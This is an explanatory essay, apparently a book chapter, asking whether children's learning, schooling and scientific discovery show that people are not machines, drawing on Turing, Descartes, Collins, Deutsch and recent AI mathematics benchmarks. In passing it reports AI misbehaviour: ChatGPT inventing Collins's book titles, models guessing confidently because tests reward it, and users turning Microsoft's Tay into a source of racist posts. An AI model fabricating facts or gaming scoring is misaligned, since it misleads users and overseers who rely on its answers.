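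A learner needs something to control when it watches, acts and asks for help. Dupoux and colleagues call this controller System M. It monitors signals such as surprise, uncertainty and tiredness, which are simpler than the sights and sounds that other systems process, and uses them to switch those systems between tasks. Some of its settings seem to be inborn and quite crude. A baby's interest in faces, for example, is a preference for a dark T-shape on a pale background, but it is enough to keep the baby looking at people.

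In current AI, engineers do the controller's job. They collect and filter the data, run the observation stage and then the reinforcement stage, measure the results and adjust the training process. Dupoux and colleagues describe this as learning "*outsourced* to human experts", a more precise version of the common complaint that AI only processes the data people gave it. A model in post-training does learn from its own attempts, but people still decide what it attempts and when it stops.

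They then propose a machine that would do all of this for itself. A set of parameters would act as genes, specifying the initial state of all three systems. During each simulated life, Systems A and B would learn from an environment under the control of a fixed System M. At the end of the life, a score would measure how well the machine had done, and an outer process modelled on evolution would use such scores to improve the genes. This would take an enormous amount of computation, because the outer process might need millions of data points and each simulated life would provide only one.

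Dupoux and colleagues think that fully autonomous learners with broad abilities are "probably decades away". Nobody has yet built the architecture they sketch, so it doesn't show that such a machine would work. But they treat what current AI lacks compared with children as a list of parts to add, so they clearly don't regard the difference as one between people and machines.

### What AI systems learn after deployment

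Whether deployed models learn "essentially nothing" depends on what counts as learning. *Continual learning* means lasting learning from experience while a system is in use, without its developers retraining it. People do this all the time. A new employee who can't find the canteen on Monday may know the way by Friday and still remember it a year later.

Large language models can learn a lot within a single task. The best systems on ARC-AGI-3 worked out the rules of games they had never played. But their weights did not change, so once the record of the game is gone, the same model has to work out the rules again.

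Many products now keep some of that record. ChatGPT and similar assistants can save facts about a user and add them to the model's input in later conversations. Coding agents can keep files of notes about a project. How a system keeps its records can greatly affect its performance, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. But those scores measure memory within a game, so they are weak evidence of whether a system would get better at a job over a year.

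Notes preserve facts better than skills. A pianist could write down everything her teacher told her and still need to practise. If a model is bad at some kind of reasoning, a note about its last mistake may help it avoid repeating it, but the next problem may need an ability its weights don't provide.

Some AI systems do change their weights while in use. Spam filters have long adjusted themselves when users mark a message as junk. Dupoux and colleagues list recent research on *test-time training*, in which a model trains briefly on the problems it is given after deployment. In one such method for language models, a second program scores several of the model's answers, and the model trains on the best ones. Researchers have done similar work on robots that correct their behaviour while operating. Dupoux and colleagues call these results exciting but "minor variations over an overall rigid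 system", compared with children, who learn a whole language in everyday life.

A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so new training can overwrite old knowledge. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that included a one, and then on sums that included a two. The network forgot the first set as it learned the second. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. People forget things too, but learning to add two doesn't make them forget how to add one.

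One partial remedy, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each weight mattered for earlier tasks and makes the important ones harder to change. Another mixes old examples with new ones, somewhat as the brain seems to replay recent experiences during sleep. In March 2026, Dupoux and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet combined such methods with the other parts they describe to make a machine that learns autonomously.

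Today's products lack continual learning partly because of technical limits and partly because developers choose to keep weights fixed. Millions of people may use the same model, and what it learned from one of them could reach the others. Safety tests done before release may no longer apply once a model has changed. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release, after users got it to post racist abuse. Dupoux and colleagues themselves warn that a system with more freedom to learn is harder to control.

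### What follows from these differences

Some of the differences are large and well supported. Developers train leading models on about 100,000 times as many words as a child hears. Models trained on about as many words as a child hears learn a lot of grammar but very little about the world. Deployed models mostly keep fixed weights, and people choose what the models learn from. These differences are good evidence for reading (b), that humans do not work the way current AI does.

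To extend this to all machines, we would need a cause that every machine shares, and none of this research identifies one. The proposed causes are the amount and kind of training text, the network's design, its random starting point, the lack of a body, and a training process that engineers control from outside. These all describe how people have built AI so far, and another machine could differ in any of them.

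Not everyone is fully capable of continual learning. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could still hold a conversation and improve at some manual skills with practice, but he could form almost no lasting memories of new events. The surgery did not make him any more of a machine, so if people are not machines, the reason can't be that they all form such memories.

The gap has still been hard to close. No entry in the 2025 Strict track beat the previous year's winning design, and even researchers who want to build a machine that learns like a child expect it to take decades. These are good reasons to doubt anyone who promises such a machine soon.

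## Does schooling show that people are not machines?

Nearly every child can learn from a teacher, but a calculator can't. The idea that the ability to learn and talk separates people from machines is much older than computers.

### Descartes and the "universal instrument"

In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes regarded the human body as a machine made by God, far better arranged than any moving figure a craftsman could build. He thought we could not tell a machine with an ape's appearance and organs from a real ape, but that two tests would always distinguish a machine from a person.

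One test is speech. Descartes could imagine a machine that asked what you wanted when you touched it in one place and cried out in pain when you touched it in another. But he did not think it could arrange words in enough different ways to reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. The other test is breadth. Descartes thought a machine might do some things better than we do, as a clock measures time better, but would fail at others. He called reason a "universal instrument" that works on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought that, in practice, no machine could contain enough arrangements for all the situations in life.

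He applied the same tests to animals. Parrots can pronounce words but cannot show that they understand them, while people born deaf invent signs. He argued that speech needs very little reason, and that some animals are easier to teach than others of their species, just as some people are. So if apes had the same kind of soul as we do, the cleverest ape should speak at least as well as the slowest child. Since no ape does, he concluded that animals have no reason at all and that the human soul could not have come from matter.

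Descartes gave a reason that would apply to every machine, not just those of his day, so his argument would cover all possible AI if it were sound. Its weakness is the claim that each action needs its own arrangement of parts. Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, contrasts Descartes's machines, which have one function each, with digital computers, which can imitate any special-purpose machine if they have enough storage and a suitable program. The same computer can play chess and translate a letter. Using the same weights each time, a large language model can reply sensibly to sentences that nobody has written before, which Descartes thought no machine could do.

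A follower of Descartes could answer that the reasoning behind these replies belongs to the people who built the model and wrote its training text. That may be true, but Descartes's tests were about what a machine can do, not where its ability came from. People also get much of their ability to speak from others.

### La Mettrie's ape

A century later, the French physician La Mettrie drew the opposite lesson from education. In *Man a Machine* (1748), he praised Descartes for proving that animals are machines and argued that people are machines too. He saw no reason why an ape could not learn a language. He proposed choosing an ape of middling age with the most intelligent face available and sending it to Johann Conrad Amman, a Swiss physician who taught deaf pupils to speak by having them watch and feel how he formed each sound. La Mettrie expected the ape to do well because, unlike those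 pupils, it could hear, and he thought proper training would make it "a little gentleman".

La Mettrie thought education worked by a simple mechanism. A word passes from one person's mouth through another's ears to the brain, while the eyes take in the shape of the thing the word stands for. In his view, a geometer learns to do difficult proofs the way a monkey learns to take its hat off and put it on again. He ranked education second to the body in importance. He thought even the best brain would be wasted without schooling, but that no school could help a brain unable to take in ideas. He also thought someone might one day build a talking man, since the inventor Jacques de Vaucanson had already built a mechanical flute player and duck.

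Descartes turned out to be closer to the truth about apes than La Mettrie. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, and after years of training she could say only about four words. Other chimpanzees later learned more than a hundred signs from American Sign Language, though researchers dispute whether any of them formed sentences. But La Mettrie could attribute these limits to the ape's brain. A chimpanzee's failure to learn language is evidence that the kind of brain a pupil starts with matters, but not that successful pupils have something immaterial.

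La Mettrie's own argument is not much better, because the fact that people can be taught fits both views. If people are machines, we would expect words to reach them through their ears and change their brains, but Descartes could say that the soul learns through the same ears. La Mettrie also gave teachers too much credit when he wrote that Amman had given his deaf pupils a soul they would otherwise never have had. Descartes was right that deaf people invent signs without instruction. In Nicaragua, from the late 1970s, deaf children at new schools developed a whole sign language among themselves while their teachers were trying to teach them to lip-read Spanish.

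### Turing's child machine

Turing proposed educating a machine partly to save work. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish a program of about a billion digits that could play the imitation game, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket".

Turing noted that an adult mind is the product of its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience that we would not call education. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then teaching it, instead of writing one for an adult mind. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", because then there would be less to program.

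The first child program would probably be a poor learner, so the experimenter would have to teach it, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution. The child machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that fixes it.

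Turing wanted to use rewards and punishments to teach the machine. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. He pointed out that these definitions do not assume that the machine has feelings.

But a pupil can't learn much from each reward or punishment, because a signal with two possible values carries at most one bit of information. Turing gave the example of a child learning to recite *Casabianca*, the poem that begins "The boy stood on the burning deck". Suppose the child could discover the text only through yes-or-no guesses, with a blow for each wrong one. Picking one letter out of 26 takes about 4.7 guesses (log₂ 26), and the poem has about a thousand letters, so a child who knew nothing about English spelling would need about 4,700 guesses. If half were wrong, he would receive more than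 2,000 blows to learn a poem that a teacher could read to him in a few minutes.

Turing therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel, through which the teacher could send orders in a symbolic language. Once trained by rewards and punishments to obey these orders, the machine would need far fewer rewards and punishments. In one version, the machine has a built-in system of logic and accepts everything its teacher says as true. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine infers that it must do its homework, and it is built to start once it infers this.

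Developers of language models use the two channels in the opposite order. Pre-training involves no rewards. Developers introduce rewards in post-training, when the model can already read an instruction.

Turing did not think his machine would need legs or the rest of a human body to learn. He based this on Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and learned language from a teacher who spelled words into her hand. Turing concluded that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions somehow. Keller's case is good evidence that a learner can manage without sight or hearing, but weaker evidence that a learner can manage without a body. She could still touch, taste and smell, and she grasped the word "water" while water from a pump ran over her hand.

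Turing argued that a machine with fixed rules can learn because learning changes other rules. The fixed rules determine how the machine will react whatever happens to it, while the others hold only for a time. In a neural network, for example, the training algorithm stays the same while it changes the weights, so the network may classify a picture as a wolf on Monday and a husky on Friday. If people are machines, the laws of nature are their fixed rules, and a child's habits and beliefs are among the things that change. School changes how people behave, but that is therefore not evidence that people aren't machines.

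Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and he recommended including some randomness. To find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, you could start at 51 and work upwards, or pick numbers at random until you hit 81. Working in order can waste a lot of time in a long stretch with no solutions, so Turing thought random search was better when many different behaviours would satisfy the teacher. He also expected that the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside a learning machine, and that it would make mistakes, as people do, because it had learned its behaviour.

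Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. He had taught one child machine a few things, but his method was too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success. His proposal for a child machine was a research plan and did not prove that a machine could be educated.

### Mays's objections

Two years later, Mays, a philosopher at Turing's own university, complained in *Can Machines Think?* (1952) that Turing described machines in psychological terms. He wondered whether "punishing" a machine meant anything more than switching its power off and on, and imagined somebody balancing a calculating machine on his knee to punish it. His warning against reading feelings into a machine is reasonable, but Turing had defined his signals by their effect on later behaviour, so he could have called them "signal A" and "signal B" without changing the plan.

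Mays also thought that the blank notebook was too simple a picture of a child. He preferred Plato's view that education draws out what is already in the child, rather than injecting information, and he suspected that a child's mind had much more structure than Turing expected. He was probably right, since children seem to start with a good deal of inherited structure. That would make a child program harder to write, but not impossible, and Turing himself had considered building a complete system of logic into one.

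Mays added that a programmed machine is no longer blank, because its programmer has given it a set of innate ideas. This is true, but children do not choose what they are born with either.

Mays's best objection was that different methods can produce the same result. He thought engineers could build a machine that did intelligence tests much faster than children, yet nobody would seriously call it intelligent. A man who picks the winner of the Derby by sticking a pin in the newspaper has not studied the horses. Mays concluded that *how* a machine does something matters more than what it does. One lucky pick is no evidence of judgement, but luck would be a poor explanation if the man picked winners every week. And if a machine learned everything that a child learns at school, but by a different method, that would support reading (b), that humans do not work as current AI does, but it would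 not show that people aren't machines.

### Do developers send their models to school?

Developers now use several methods that resemble teaching. A mathematics teacher usually works through a problem on the board before the class tries one. Similarly, in post-training, developers give a model thousands of examples of good answers. A pupil may need only two or three examples, and she can ask why the teacher took a step. Once trained, a model can also pick up a method from a few examples in the prompt, though usually only for that conversation.

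Schools also teach easy things before hard ones. In pre-training, a model may process text about quantum mechanics before nursery rhymes. In 2009 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave the name *curriculum learning* to training that starts with easy material. Many teams tried it in the first BabyLM Challenge, mostly with little success.

The difficulty of the material matters more in reinforcement learning. In one common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, none scores above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. If each attempt scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, the variance of the scores is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when *p* is one half. Developers therefore look for problems that the model solves some of the time, much as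 a good teacher avoids exercises that are far too hard or too easy. But a teacher may also know why a pupil is stuck, for example because she missed last week's lesson.

A teacher can mark the final answer, mark each line of working or write a comment. Developers have used versions of all three to train AI models. If only the final answer counts, training can strengthen bad reasoning that happened to produce the right answer. A pupil who reads "You forgot the minus sign" can understand the mistake and avoid it in the next exercise. A language model can often do the same within a conversation, but an adjustment to its weights does not come with an explanation.

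In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues trace this weakness to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied rewards and behaviour and ignored what happened inside the learner. They argue that reinforcement learning inherited behaviourism's inability to distinguish a learner that knows the rule from one that has memorized the right responses. They cite models that could solve competition mathematics problems but failed when a question combined two primary-school problems.

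Schools have the same difficulty with pupils who cram for exams. The criticism applies less to a language model than to a system that starts from nothing, because the model has learned a lot before it receives its first reward. Eponon and colleagues propose a design that keeps reasoning, identity and memory separate, so they evidently think a different machine could do better.

Developers can also use a stronger model to train a weaker one, a method called *distillation*. Given a photograph of a dog, the stronger model produces a probability for every label, perhaps 90% for "dog", 9% for "wolf" and almost nothing for "bus". The weaker model learns to match all of these numbers rather than just the label "dog", so it also learns that dogs look more like wolves than like buses. No human teacher can pass on her knowledge this precisely. Developers can even copy a model's trained weights instead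 of training a new one, whereas every child has to learn to read from the beginning.

The methods are therefore partly alike, and some of the differences favour the machine. But children also learn a good deal at school outside lessons. They find out when a joke has gone too far, whom they can trust, and what happens to people who tell lies. The training just described includes nothing like this social experience.

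### Collins on joining a society

Collins (2024), a sociologist at Cardiff University, argues in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that human intelligence belongs to societies more than to individuals, and that the brain's main function is to extract knowledge from the groups around it. He says a child's fluency in a language depends on the society she grows up in, just as a thermometer's reading depends on the liquid it is placed in.

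He pictures a society as groups within groups, like the florets of a cauliflower. Almost everyone in it shares a language, a moral code and a sense of what is clean and what is dirty. It contains smaller groups such as footballers and physicists, and the physicists include those who study gravitational waves. New members of a group have to acquire its *tacit knowledge*, which members use but cannot fully put into words. Passing as a physicist among physicists is much harder than passing as a person who wears shoelaces, which anyone can do just by claiming to be one.

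Collins divides this process, which he calls *socialization*, into three stages. Primary socialization takes place in the family, where small children learn to speak and to tell right from wrong. Secondary socialization starts at school, where they learn to read, write and do more specialized things. Tertiary socialization takes place in higher education and skilled work.

In his view, language models go through these stages in the wrong order. They learn from the internet, with no family to teach them first that lying is wrong, and developers then try to make them behave, which he calls being "retrospectively socialised". He thinks this is why they make things up. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six of his books. One had an incorrect title and date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered titles of other people's books. He concluded that ChatGPT does not know what truth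 is.

The explanation is plausible, but there are others. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI argued that models make things up partly because common tests give more credit for a confident guess than for "I don't know". If so, developers could reduce the problem by changing how they score answers, without giving the model anything like a childhood. Both explanations may be partly true. To compare them, researchers could train two models on the same text, but have one of them learn first from conversations with people who care whether it tells the truth.

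Collins thinks that language models might one day understand speech and recognize objects well enough to acquire the equivalent of primary socialization. He has become more positive about them. In his 2019 book, he argued against the idea that deep learning had brought AI close to imitating human thought, according to Baum's review, *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2020). By 2024, he was writing that the new systems undergo something "much closer to human socialisation" than older programs did, because they learn from human language instead of following a programmer's rules.

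Collins's own research also suggests that a body may matter less than one would expect. He believes that people who spend enough time in conversation with a group can master its way of talking without being able to do what its members do. He calls this *interactional expertise*. He tested this himself after years among gravitational-wave physicists. When other physicists compared his written answers to technical questions with a real physicist's, they could not reliably tell which were his. So a machine without hands might still join a community by talking to it. But Collins already had a body and a childhood when he met the physicists, so his success doesn't show that a learner could start with conversation alone.

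He has since continued the comparison in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026), which compares how language models gather data with how people build scientific knowledge. One example is a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained how they chose to ignore a paper from the fringe of their field. Such a paper can look respectable to an outsider, and a graduate student may learn only by talking to colleagues that nobody takes it seriously. A model that has read the paper but never heard those conversations is in the outsider's position. This is a serious disadvantage for a system that learns mainly from published text, but a system that took part in the conversations would not have it.

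### Fjelland on being "in the world"

The Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland makes the stronger claim, in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020), that AGI is impossible in principle. He builds on Dreyfus's view that computers cannot become intelligent because they have no body, no childhood and no cultural practice. On this view, a person understands what a chair is by growing up among people who sit on chairs.

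Part of his case concerns tacit knowledge. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebars to the left, and so rides in a series of small curves. For a given angle of tilt, the curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this formula, and knowing it would not help them ride. Fjelland takes the example from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who thought that science also rests on such skills, since students learn to run experiments from someone who already knows how. Programmers can't put a skill into a program if nobody can write it down.

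Neural networks weaken this part of the argument because they learn a skill from examples, so nobody has to write it down. Fjelland accepts that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, can handle tacit knowledge. But he argues that it does so only in an idealized world with exact rules, not in the human world that Dreyfus had in mind.

He also mentions a network that seemed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the researchers had deliberately chosen the pictures to produce this fault so they could test a way of exposing it.

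He mainly argues that computers are not "in the world". He says they cannot understand causes because they cannot intervene and see what happens. He writes that computers will never have human-like intelligence "as long as" they have no upbringing, no culture of their own and no way of acting on their surroundings.

Even if that sentence is true, the words "as long as" mean that it rules out only machines that do not grow up, belong to a culture and act. To show that AGI is impossible in principle, Fjelland would also have to show that no machine could ever do these things. Robots already push objects and measure the results, and the AI agents that played the ARC-AGI-3 games found out the rules by acting. Fjelland could fairly object that a game is another idealized world, but that objection would not apply to a robot in a kitchen.

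A defender of Fjelland can say that being in the world means more than having a location and moving things about. The philosopher Martin Heidegger, whose work Dreyfus drew on, held that people first encounter a hammer as something to build with, because they have projects and care how they turn out. A robot that hammers all day may not care whether the house stands up. This is a better argument, but it depends on whether a machine could care about anything, and no longer on school, bodies or culture as such. Today's robots do not seem to care, but we can't conclude from this that no machine could.

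Dreyfus was more cautious than Fjelland, since he never ruled out a machine with a humanlike body and nervous system. In 2007 he wrote that a successful program would have to include a model of a body very much like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background. He thought this was far beyond anything researchers could build. He died in 2017, before large language models became good at conversation without any of these things.

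A machine with a suitable body might still fail to join a society because of how people treated it. Children become members partly because adults forgive their mistakes, expect them to improve, and talk to them as members long before they can reply. Turing's joke about the other children therefore had a serious point. If the pupils at a school never included a robot in their games, it would miss much of what they learn from one another, even if it were capable of learning the same things.

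## Does doing science show that people are not machines?

Schools mostly pass on what somebody already knows, whereas scientists find out things that nobody knew. Science may therefore seem a better place to look for something no machine could do. The argument is:

1. Scientists create explanations that go beyond their data.
2. Machines only extend patterns in data.
3. So scientists are not machines.

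A pattern is different from an explanation. In 1619 Johannes Kepler published a rule connecting a planet's distance from the Sun with the length of its year. If *a* is the distance in multiples of the Earth's and *T* is the length of the year in Earth years, then *T*²/*a*³ is about 1 for every planet. For Jupiter, *T* is 11.86 and *a* is 5.20, so *T*² and *a*³ are both about 141. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Pat Langley wrote a program called BACON that rediscovered this rule from a table of distances and year lengths by looking for combinations of the numbers that stayed constant.

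Isaac Newton explained why the rule holds. The Sun, with mass *M*, pulls a planet of mass *m* with a force of *GMm*/*a*², where *G* is a constant. Keeping the planet on a circular orbit takes a force of 4π²*ma*/*T*². Setting the two equal gives *T*²/*a*³ = 4π²/(*GM*). The planet's mass cancels out, which is why every planet has the same ratio. But the ratio does depend on the mass of whatever is at the centre. For Io, a moon of Jupiter, it is about 1,047 times as large as for the planets, so the Sun must be about 1,047 times as massive as Jupiter, a result BACON could not have got from a table of planets.

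But BACON was one simple program, and line 2 has to be true of every possible machine.

### Lovelace, Hartree and Turing on originality

Ada Lovelace wrote an early version of line 2 in 1843, when she described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to do. She also wrote that it could follow a piece of mathematics but could not anticipate "any analytical relations or truths".

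Turing found the remark in a book by the physicist Douglas Hartree, who cautioned that it did not rule out building electronic equipment that would "think for itself" or learn. Hartree considered it an exciting open question whether this was possible in principle, but the machines built or planned in Lovelace's day did not seem to have this property.

Turing agreed, and suggested that even the Analytical Engine might have been able to originate things. The Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that originates things, if such a machine is possible. Lovelace had no evidence that the Engine could do this, and Turing did not blame her for claiming less.

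Turing then asked how people could be certain that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", or the result of following well-known general principles. Newton, for example, had learned Kepler's rule from books. The objector therefore has to say what originality requires, though Turing's question doesn't show that human originality is an illusion. No scientist is original in the sense of starting from nothing. If originality means making something new out of what other people supplied, we have to look at what machines produce to judge whether they are original.

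Some objectors say instead that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because he worked out what they would do hurriedly and carelessly. This reply is weak on its own, since dice can surprise us too. His better point was that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. The usual axioms of arithmetic fit on one page, and people have spent centuries working out what follows from them. A machine that only draws consequences could therefore still produce a result nobody knew.

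### Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull on explanation

The best-known modern version of line 2 is *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), a New York Times essay by the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull. They ask the reader to imagine holding an apple and letting go. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, because of gravity or the curvature of space-time. It therefore covers cases that never happen, such as dropping an apple on the Moon.

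They say that intelligence is the ability to think about what could and could not be the case, as well as what is and will be. In their view, programs like ChatGPT lack this ability because they work with probabilities and can learn equally well that the Earth is flat or that it is round. They add that such programs can learn languages that are impossible for humans as easily as they learn real ones.

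Their conclusion is about machine learning programs of this type. They call the defects of these programs ineradicable, but they write only that the day when mechanical minds surpass human brains "may come" and is not yet dawning. They even describe human grammar as part of an inborn "operating system". On their account, the mind is a more economical and better-designed system than ChatGPT, which does not rule out that it is a machine.

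The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, replied in *The False Promise of Chomskyism* (2023) that Chomsky had inspired sixty years of failed attempts to build machines that could converse, and was now condemning the attempt that had succeeded. His complaint about the record is fair, but it doesn't address the point about explanation, because a program might converse well without explaining anything.

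In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. They trained small GPT-2 models on ordinary English and on altered versions that no community would speak. In some versions they shuffled the words of each sentence, and in another they put the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural exactly four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions, so the claim was wrong, at least for these models. But slower learning doesn't show that a model can identify a language as impossible.

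Language models can also recite Newton's explanation of Kepler's rule. This proves little, because the explanation is in their training text, and even a student can recite it without understanding it. A fair test would use results that were not in the training data.

### Felin and Holweg on beliefs that run ahead of data

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg go further. They argue that AI is backward-looking and imitative because it predicts from past data, while people reason from theories about causes and can produce something new. Their example is a language model trained in 1633, the year the Church tried Galileo. It would have described the Earth as standing still, because nearly all of its training text did.

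Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. In the 1890s the data were discouraging. Eminent scientists doubted that such flight was practical, the heaviest birds could barely fly or not fly at all, and Otto Lilienthal, the leading glider pilot, died in a crash in 1896. Wilbur and Orville Wright believed in it anyway and divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. When their gliders produced less lift than the published figures predicted, they built a wind tunnel and tested around 200 wing shapes. They flew in December 1903. Felin and Holweg call such a gap between what people believe and what the data support a *data–belief asymmetry*. They think it leads people to run the experiments that produce new data.

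This is a good description of how the Wrights worked. The example of 1633 is less convincing as an argument about machines. Most educated people of 1633 had read the same books and also thought that the Earth stood still, so a model that gave the same answer would have matched typical human thinking. Galileo also had a telescope and had seen moons going round Jupiter, so a fair comparison would give the machine a telescope as well.

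The Wrights are also an example chosen because they succeeded. Inventors of perpetual motion machines also held beliefs that went far beyond the data, and they were wrong. The Wrights succeeded because they tested their ideas and changed them when the tests went badly, and machines can do at least some of that. *The Automation of Science* (2009), by Ross King and colleagues, describes Adam, a laboratory robot that studied yeast. Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes but did not know which genes coded for them. Adam used a logical model of yeast chemistry to propose candidate genes, chose experiments to test the proposals, grew the yeast and measured the results. King's team then confirmed some of Adam's conclusions by hand.

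A defender of Felin and Holweg can correctly reply that people gave Adam its model of yeast and decided what a hypothesis should look like, and Adam's achievement did not match Galileo's. But Adam generated new data to test a causal hypothesis, which goes beyond imitating past data.

A system that learns from records of the past can still experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert who ran experiments in simulated worlds and then used the results. When the agents could act for themselves, they found and used causal links that had never appeared in the recordings. These worlds had only a few variables, and nobody knows how far the result extends to a real laboratory.

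Felin and Holweg criticise the whole comparison between minds and computers, and they often write "AI" where their evidence is about language models. Their argument supports reading (b), that people do not work as current AI does, more strongly than it supports any claim about all possible AI.

### Deutsch, who accepts the premise and rejects the conclusion

The physicist David Deutsch wrote in *Creative Blocks* (2012) that the attempt to build AGI had made no progress in sixty years. Like Chomsky, he thinks that the ability to create explanations sets people apart, and that no amount of extrapolation from data is equivalent to it.

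Deutsch gives an example from his own life. He had seen the year on calendars thousands of times, and it had always begun with "19". A learner that only extended the pattern would have expected "19" for ever. Deutsch was not surprised to see "20" in the year 2000, because he knew how calendars work. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that all knowledge grows in this way, as people guess at explanations and then criticise the guesses.

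Yet Deutsch is sure that a machine could do this, because of a principle about physics and computation. He regards the brain as a computer running a program that nobody yet understands. He thinks we lack a philosophical theory of how minds create explanations, and that once somebody has one, a programmer could in principle put it into a machine.

Deutsch therefore accepts line 2 for every AI system of his day but denies line 3. These positions are consistent, because if people are machines running the right program and existing AI runs the wrong one, existing AI will fail to explain things and people will still be machines. Anyone who infers line 3 from the failure of existing AI must show what is wrong with Deutsch's position. More examples of the failure won't do that, because he expects them.

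The AI researcher Ben Goertzel disagreed with Deutsch about why no one had built AGI. In *The real reasons we don't have AGI yet* (2012), he blamed weak hardware, too little funding and the difficulty of getting many components to work together, rather than a gap in philosophy. AI has since improved greatly as developers got faster chips and far more money, which supports Goertzel on hardware and funding. Deutsch can reply that the resulting systems still do not create explanations.

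In a public conversation in Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch whether a future model would change his mind if it worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that it would.

### Open problems in mathematics

Most of the recent evidence comes from mathematics, where it is easier to tell whether a machine has found something new, though people still make mistakes about this. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, had marked them "open" because he did not know of those papers.

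A more careful test followed in September 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose 68 unsolved problems that he considered both important and difficult (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Five AI models each tried every problem once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The models had no internet access but could consult a stored collection of papers. They had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

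GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. One of Astra's solutions was a proof, and the other was a counterexample to a statement Erdős had asked about. Nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 problems when Epoch AI assembled them, so the model could not have copied either result from its training data.

Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. They raised the total to five problems, at a cost of over $220,000:

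| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the benchmark's budget would have cut those attempts short. Writing a proof in Lean also adds a lot of work. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points in the plane, its proof was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines long in Lean. A failure on this benchmark may therefore mean that a model could not find a proof, or that it reached the budget limit while writing one down.

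Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from a single OpenAI release.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI made that release on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from a model that the public could not use. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. We can't calculate a success rate from these figures, because some manuscripts concern the same problem and OpenAI may have left out solutions it thought minor.

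A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign had invalidated a central argument, and revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and that Lean had verified only one.

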